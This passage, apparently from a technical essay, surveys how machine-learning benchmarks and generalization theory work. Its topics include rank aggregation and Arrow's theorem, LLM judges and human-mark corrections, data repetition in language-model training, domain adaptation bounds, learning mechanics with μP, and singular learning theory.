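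Adding model C moves B ahead of A, even though C comes last overall and never beats B. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century that if a rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates respects unanimous preferences and never lets the order of two candidates depend on a third, then a single voter, here a single task, must decide everything. Averaging scores instead of ranks would keep C from affecting the order of A and B, but tasks on which scores vary widely would then dominate the result. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can change the order at the top, and that the more diverse the tasks are, the more sensitive the ranking must be to irrelevant changes. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for workable ways to benchmark models on several criteria despite Arrow's result.

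The last problem in Hardt's essay is who should mark the answers. As models overtake the people who evaluate them, researchers turn to other models as judges, and these judges favour themselves. Statisticians can correct some of the bias by having people mark a small share of the answers and adjusting the judge's average score by its average error on those answers. But when the new model is at least as good as the judge, which is when people most need the help, even the best correction is worth no more than doubling the number of human marks. By Hoeffding's inequality, 500 human marks give a margin of error of 6.1 points at 95 per cent confidence and 1,000 give 4.3, so a judge that can mark a million answers for almost nothing adds little to 500 human marks.

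### What a score measures

Suppose all three conditions for a valid test score hold. The score then estimates the risk on one problem, with one scoring rule and one source of data. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that most of the conclusions people draw from benchmarks go further and need extra assumptions, as the conclusions of psychologists do when they infer intelligence from the answers to a test. Their method is to state the intended conclusion exactly, list the assumptions that would make it follow from the scores, gather evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They apply it to three benchmarks:

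| Conclusion from the scores | What else must be true |
|---|---|
| Higher ImageNet scores mean progress in image classification | ImageNet represents the general task well, and other reasonable tests of it give similar results |
| The model with the best WeatherBench score is the one to use for forecasts | The scoring rule reflects the consequences of decisions based on the forecasts |
| Poor scores in the Fragile Families Challenge mean that people's lives are unpredictable | The sample was large enough, and the researchers had measured the relevant facts about each person |

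In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict events in young people's lives, and all their models did poorly. A test set can show this, but no number of test cases can show whether a better model is possible. A low score can come from noise in the outcomes, missing information or a poor choice of models, and these causes correspond to different terms in the decomposition of risk.

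The ImageNet replication studies provide some of the evidence that Freiesleben and Zezulka ask for. The designs rank in the same order on quite different pictures, which supports the claim of progress. But the accuracy drops of 11 to 14 points are evidence against treating 83 per cent as a model's general accuracy on photographs.

Drawing on Hardt's work, *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) accepts benchmarks as a reliable way to rank models trained on the same data across related tasks. It objects to comparing language models with people on tests designed for people. A model that beats a group of people on one test may not beat them on a related test without retraining, so stable rankings among image classifiers don't support claims that a model has reached human level.

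## Whether the gap between training and test error is the right thing to explain

Generalization bounds and test sets both concern how a predictor performs on new cases from the same source as its training data. Some critics would object to this focus even if every bound were tight. A model that sees each example only once has hardly any gap between training and test error, people use models on cases unlike the training data, and a bound can show that a predictor works without explaining why.

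### Training on each example once

Suppose training uses each example once, and a program records the model's loss on each example just before the model learns from it. The weights at that point depend only on earlier examples, so the new example serves as a test example. The average of the recorded losses is therefore an unbiased estimate of the model's average risk during training. The lookup table would have a high average loss, because it misclassifies about nine in ten new photographs.

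When training error is measured this way, there is no gap between training and test error to bound. The open question is why the loss falls at all, and how fast.

For linear predictors, Hardt and Recht answer it with a standard analysis of stochastic gradient descent. Let w\* be the best weights and w_t the weights just before example t. The loss is convex and at least as large as the count of mistakes, its slope with respect to the score is at most C, and inputs have length at most D. The weights start at zero, and the step size α is constant.

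1. A step on example t reduces the squared distance to w\* by at least 2α times the difference between the losses of w_t and w\* on that example, minus α²C²D² for overshooting.
2. Neither w_t nor w\* depends on example t, so on average these two losses equal the two risks. This step requires a fresh example.
3. The squared distance starts at ‖w\*‖² and can't fall below zero, which limits the total reduction over n steps.
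4. Adding up the steps and choosing the best α shows that the average of all the weight vectors has an expected risk of at most

R(w\*) + C D ‖w\*‖ / √n.

If some boundary separates the whole population with margin γ, the bound on the error rate becomes D/(γ√n). With inputs of length 1, a margin of 0.1 and 50,000 examples, the bound is 4.5 per cent. The earlier margin bound gave 9.6 per cent for the same numbers, but it needed wide margins only on the training sample, and it held with high probability instead of on average.

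Hardt and Recht also apply the idea of predicting the next example to least-norm linear predictors that fit every training example exactly. Their training error is zero, so the gap equals the risk. When a new example is added, the old weights' squared error on it is at most D² times the resulting increase in the squared norm of the weights, where D is the maximum length of an input. The squared errors over the whole sequence therefore add up to at most D² times the final squared norm. If inputs have length 1 and the norm reaches 20 after 50,000 examples, the average squared error on the next example is at most 400/50,000, or 0.008. Applying this bound to the final predictor requires assuming that more data never raise the expected error, which is false in the regression with 110 features.

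Neither argument covers deep networks, whose loss is not convex.

### Fitting a model or teaching a student

Boaz Barak, a co-author of the work on self-supervised features, thinks the usual puzzle about overparameterized networks is secondary. Like Wilson, he points out in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* that language models are typically not overparameterized, and adds that this makes their performance no less mysterious.

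Barak cites the "deep bootstrap" experiments, in which Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi compared networks trained repeatedly on limited data with networks that saw each example once. Modern designs behaved similarly in both settings until the repeated training began to overfit. This suggests a different split of the risk, into the risk after the same amount of training on fresh data and the extra risk from reusing data. When the extra risk is small, the main thing to explain is how quickly a network learns from fresh data.

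Barak also contrasts fitting a statistical model with teaching mathematics to a student. In classical statistics, mixing data from two sources makes the problem harder, and extra data bring diminishing returns. A student who practises algebra as well as calculus gets no worse at calculus, and sometimes suddenly understands an idea. Barak thinks self-supervised learning is more like teaching a student, because varied data help, the learned features are useful for many tasks, and some abilities appear abruptly as models grow.

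The weakest part of Barak's argument is the evidence for abrupt gains, because his main example has only three model sizes, as he acknowledges in the post. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reports instead that the test loss of large models falls along a smooth power law as data, computing power and model size increase. Such a power law implies diminishing returns. Barak also criticizes only classical statistics as textbooks present it. The one-pass analysis is itself statistical theory, so his objection counts against treating the gap between training and test error as the thing to explain, and much less against statistics.

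### Training on the same text again

One-pass training needs a constant supply of new data, and language-model developers are running short of it. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards abundant computing power and scarce data, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) calls data repetition "already widespread".

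Repeating training data too many times causes ordinary overfitting. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens. Repeating the data lowered the loss on new text at first, but further repetition raised it.

The most detailed measurements come from Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*. They compared each repeated run with a run of the same length on fresh text, for models of 23 to 361 million parameters. The extra loss on held-out text, in bits per byte, was close to

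0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (number of passes − 1) × parameters / unique tokens.

With a billion unique tokens, this formula gives the following values:

| Parameters | Extra loss after 4 passes | Extra loss after 16 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.006 | 0.031 |
| 300 million | 0.018 | 0.10 |

A second pass over the same text was nearly as good as new text, with each repeated token worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. With a fixed collection of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss.

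The ratio of parameters to data, which appears under a square root in the classical bounds, is therefore a useful predictor again. But the new formula is a curve fitted to experiments, and it doesn't account for the order in which text is repeated. Replaying the text in consecutive blocks raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with other runs that had the same number of parameters, tokens and passes. Regularization also matters again. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws* reports that strong weight decay reduced overfitting by about 70 per cent.

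Developers also often repeat training data in *post-training*, the later stage in which they teach a language model to follow instructions or reason at length. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that Olmo 3's developers made two passes over more than two million examples, and that Llama 3's made several passes over theirs. The paper favours repeating examples over adding more when models learn from long worked solutions.

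The one-pass objection is correct about one-pass training, but it applies to less of current practice than it did when Barak wrote. Reusing data has only a minor effect over two passes, but a theory that ignored reuse would leave out an important source of error when training runs for sixteen passes or uses a small post-training set.

### Cases unlike the training data

A guarantee for i.i.d. data bounds the average loss, or risk, under one distribution, and it extends to another only with a further assumption. One simple assumption is that no kind of case becomes more than k times as common as before. The new risk is then at most k times the old one. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the training distribution and the model is later used only on that group, k is 100. A model with an error rate of 1 per cent on the training distribution could therefore be wrong on every case in the group.

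In an article in Communications of the ACM, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, who co-wrote the first informative generalization bounds for deep networks, warns that a tool that generalizes well on average may fail on underrepresented people, such as dark-skinned people in facial recognition data. Dziugaite adds that memorizing training examples can help with such small groups.

If the new cases include kinds that never occurred in training, no finite k exists. Hardt and Recht concede that their chapter on generalization leaves out "important questions of *extrapolation*". They add that overparameterized models can fail dramatically after even small changes in the environment.

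Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed the basic bound for this problem, which researchers call *domain adaptation*, in the 2000s. Let R_old be the risk under the training distribution and R_new the risk under the new one. For two labels, every predictor f in the hypothesis class satisfies

R_new(f) ≤ R_old(f) + d + J.

- For any two predictors in the class, compare how often they disagree on old inputs with how often they disagree on new ones. d is the largest difference that any pair produces.
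- J is the lowest total of old and new risk that a single predictor in the class can achieve.

To prove the bound, let h be the predictor that achieves J. R_new(f) is at most R_new(h) plus the rate at which f and h disagree on new inputs, by the argument that Bazinet and colleagues use for surrogates. That rate is at most d higher than on old inputs. On old inputs, f and h can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most R_old(f) + R_old(h). Adding these up gives the bound.

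Unlabelled examples are enough to estimate d, but J depends on the labels of new cases. Suppose the new photographs look exactly like the old ones, but the two labels have swapped meanings, so a classifier that was always right is now always wrong. Since the inputs are the same, d is zero, and J, which equals 1, accounts for the whole failure. Somebody with enough labels from the new source to estimate J could use them to test f directly. Somebody without such labels has to assume that some predictor works well on both sources.

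The random-label experiments undermine this bound as well, because d is also a problem for deep networks. If a class can produce every labelling of the available photographs, it contains two predictors that agree on all the old photographs and disagree on all the new ones. The estimate of d is then 1, so the bound is vacuous even if the change in the photographs is trivial.

Observed regularities are more informative than the theorem. Besides the replicated ImageNet tests, Barak cites work by Miller and colleagues in which the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers on a different collection, CINIC-10, rises almost linearly with their accuracy on CIFAR-10. An engineer could use this relationship to predict a new classifier's accuracy on CINIC-10, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a third collection. The statistician Andrea Montanari told Communications of the ACM that researchers were still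 far from a principled remedy for the egregious errors that networks sometimes make on unfamiliar inputs.

For large collections of text, it may be unclear what distribution the training data came from. Barak told the same magazine that a mathematical definition of generalization requires samples from some distribution over a population, and that real datasets don't arise that way. A language model learns to predict the next token of existing documents, and people then ask it to solve their own problems. The new task differs from the training task in both its loss and its inputs.

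### What an explanation would have to do

Hardt and Recht end their chapter by asking what a successful theory of generalization should do and what formal criteria it should meet. They suggest that even a theory without precise numbers may be valuable if it leads to better algorithms.

Dziugaite argued in Communications of the ACM that measuring a network on held-out data is precise but "essentially silent" as an explanation, while theories that ignore the data can't explain deep learning in practice. "Any satisfactory theory of generalization should lie between those two regimes," Dziugaite said.

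These remarks, together with the failures of earlier bounds, suggest five criteria:

1. The theory uses only information available without labelled test data, since otherwise it amounts to a measurement.
2. It gives different answers where results differ, for example between true and random labels or between Inception and a perceptron.
3. Its predictions for ordinary networks are close to the measured values.
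4. It identifies changes to the data, the design or the training that improve results when people try them.
5. It states where it stops applying, including what happens when the data change.

A test score fails the first criterion and satisfies the third. The VC dimension satisfies the first but fails the second and third. Margin theory meets the first and fourth criteria for support vector machines. Compression bounds with a prior fixed in advance meet the first criterion and distinguish true labels from random ones, but they are still loose and do not explain why training finds compressible networks.

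The third criterion shouldn't outweigh everything else. Barak notes that Ptolemy's Earth-centred model predicted the planets' positions better than the first version of Copernicus's model. But Copernicus's simpler model led to Kepler's laws and Newton's explanation of them. So a new theory whose numerical predictions are poor may still be worth pursuing, as long as experiments can refute some of its claims.

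### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning is already emerging, which they call *learning mechanics* by analogy with the branches of physics. It would describe how weights, internal features and errors change during training. Like statistical physics, it focuses on averages over many components. They prioritise accurate predictions of typical behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds.

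Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and they accept this for the sake of a simple account of realistic ones. A constructed problem like Nagarajan and Kolter's would therefore count little against a theory of typical training runs, though it would refute a claim about all distributions. But users of such a theory lose the assurance that a classical guarantee gives for every distribution.

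The clearest success concerns the *learning rate*, the size of each training step. Engineers want to tune it on a small network, which takes less compute, and then use the same rate on a large one. With the usual settings this fails, because the best rate falls as the layers get wider.

Each unit in a network adds up contributions from all the units in the previous layer. The initial weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel, and 100 times as many units make the sum only about 10 times larger. The changes that training makes to the weights tend to push the sum in the same direction, so their total contribution becomes 100 times larger. The initial weights and the training steps must therefore shrink at different rates as the network widens.

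Greg Yang and co-workers calculated which scaling rules give sensible training in the limit of infinite width. Apart from rules under which training explodes or does nothing, they found two kinds of behaviour. In one, the features stay frozen at their random starting values, so the network acts like a linear model on those features. In the other, the features change during training, as they do in practice. The rule that produces this second behaviour is the *maximal update parameterization*, or μP. In experiments with transformers under μP, the best learning rate barely changed with width.

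This meets the fourth criterion better than most of deep learning theory does. But the mathematics describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the rule works so well at ordinary widths. They also list other predictions, with varying success:

| Quantity | Prediction | How far it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for a larger batch | Doubles when the batch doubles | For plain stochastic gradient descent; adaptive methods follow a square-root rule |
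| Sharpest curvature of the training loss | Levels off near 2 divided by the learning rate | When each step uses all the data; the earlier rise in curvature has no full explanation |
| Test error of networks that are linear in their weights | Follows from the design and the structure of the data | Accurate, but these networks learn no features and often need more data than real ones |
| How fast test loss falls with more data or parameters | None that works across realistic settings | Open |

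The curvature prediction comes from a short calculation. Near the bottom of a bowl with curvature c, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If η is 0.01 and c is 250, the factor is −1.5, so each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away. Steps get closer to the bottom only while c is below 2/η, which is 200 here. Networks train right at this limit, and Simon and colleagues describe a further calculation of how the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. They consider it unclear why this sometimes improves results on new data.

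The last row of the table matters most for one-pass training. The test loss follows a power law, but nobody can reliably calculate its exponent from the dataset and the design. Small differences in the exponent have large effects. If the reducible part of the loss falls as (amount of data)^(−0.1), ten times as much data removes 21 per cent of it; with an exponent of −0.2, it removes 37 per cent. Simon and colleagues treat predicting these exponents as a decisive test of any theory of scaling, and learning mechanics has not yet passed it.

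They regard the statistical approach as complementary to their own. They think it correctly identifies a preference for simple functions, and that the remaining task is to work out how training and natural data produce this preference.

LawrenceC, who wrote the retrospective on the random-label paper, described the programme in *Quick paper review* as a theory of important aspects of deep learning more than of deep learning as a whole. LawrenceC's partial retraction, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, calls μP perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory, but denies that the work on wide networks addresses the puzzles that Zhang and colleagues and Nagarajan and Kolter raised. A commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* was harsher, saying that the ambitions of learning mechanics had shrunk so far that it was no longer interesting.

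That last judgement undervalues a prediction that engineers can use. But LawrenceC's narrower point is correct, because a rule for choosing the learning rate doesn't explain why the trained network predicts well.

### Singular learning theory

*Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, aims more directly at generalization. Jesse Hoogland, who advocates building on it, writes in *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* that classical theory "makes the wrong assumptions, takes the wrong limits, uses the wrong metrics" and pursues the wrong objectives. Hoogland objects that uniform bounds treat all predictors in a class alike and that they must hold for every data source. Both objections are familiar from the random-label experiments.

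The theory starts from the fact that many different weight settings can give the same predictor. Its core quantity, the *learning coefficient* λ, measures how quickly the region of good weights shrinks as the allowed loss approaches the minimum. The volume of weights with a loss within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Two models illustrate the difference. Each has two weights, a and b, that lie between −1 and 1. The first has loss a² + b², which has a single minimum at a = b = 0. The second model uses only the product of the weights and has loss a²b², which is minimized at every point where a = 0 or b = 0.

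| Allowed loss ε | Share of weights within ε, bowl | Share of weights within ε, product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.008% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00008% | 0.8% |

Making the standard 100 times stricter shrinks the good region by a factor of 100 for the bowl but only about 7 for the product. The learning coefficient is 1 for the bowl and 1/2 for the product. In general, the coefficient is half the number of weights when a model's loss is an ordinary bowl, and it can be much smaller when many settings of the weights are equivalent.

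Watanabe connected this quantity to prediction for Bayesian learners, which average over all weights according to their posterior probability. If the model can represent the truth, then for large n the learner's average loss on new cases exceeds the minimum by approximately

λ / n.

The loss here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. For a model with a million weights and 50,000 examples, the formula would give an excess loss of 10 if the loss were shaped like an ordinary bowl. That is far worse than guessing at random among ten labels, which has a loss of 2.3. If λ is only 500, the excess is 0.01. The formula approximates the excess loss, whereas a generalization bound gives only an upper limit.

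The theory also predicts how a Bayesian learner chooses between regions of weights. The marginal likelihood of a region, after taking its logarithm and changing the sign, is approximately

n × (lowest loss in the region) + λ ln n,

and the learner favours the region where this is smallest. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 50. The learner prefers the simpler region until it has seen about 43,000 examples and the more accurate one from then on. Structural risk minimization makes a similar trade with a penalty that somebody chose in advance. Here the trade follows from Bayes's rule. Some researchers use this picture to look for sudden changes in what networks learn during training.

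The main difficulty is that people train networks with gradient descent and use only one setting of the weights. A reader of *Maybe I was too harsh* asked whether singular learning theory had already explained why such training generalizes, and even a defender of the theory answered that it hadn't. The defender said the theory shows that very large models *can* generalize well under Bayesian learning, which doesn't sufficiently explain why real ones do. The defender expects future work to show that the posterior probabilities of different regions of weight space largely determine where gradient descent goes. Another reply pointed out that the theory shows that networks strongly favour some solutions, but not why those solutions suit the data people care about.

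A second dispute concerns the large-n approximation. One critic argued that for networks with more weights than training examples, the terms the approximation drops may matter more than those it keeps. The defender replied that physicists use similar approximations successfully and that experiments have to settle where they are valid. The critic also doubted that current methods for estimating λ in large networks measure it.

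By the five criteria, singular learning theory has a precise result for an idealized learner, and its core quantity, λ, depends on the data as well as the model. But λ depends on the true relation between inputs and labels, which nobody knows beforehand, so researchers have to estimate λ from trained networks. The theory doesn't yet predict the test error of an ordinary network trained by gradient descent, and none of its established results corresponds to the learning-rate rule. The formula λ/n also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't address extrapolation.
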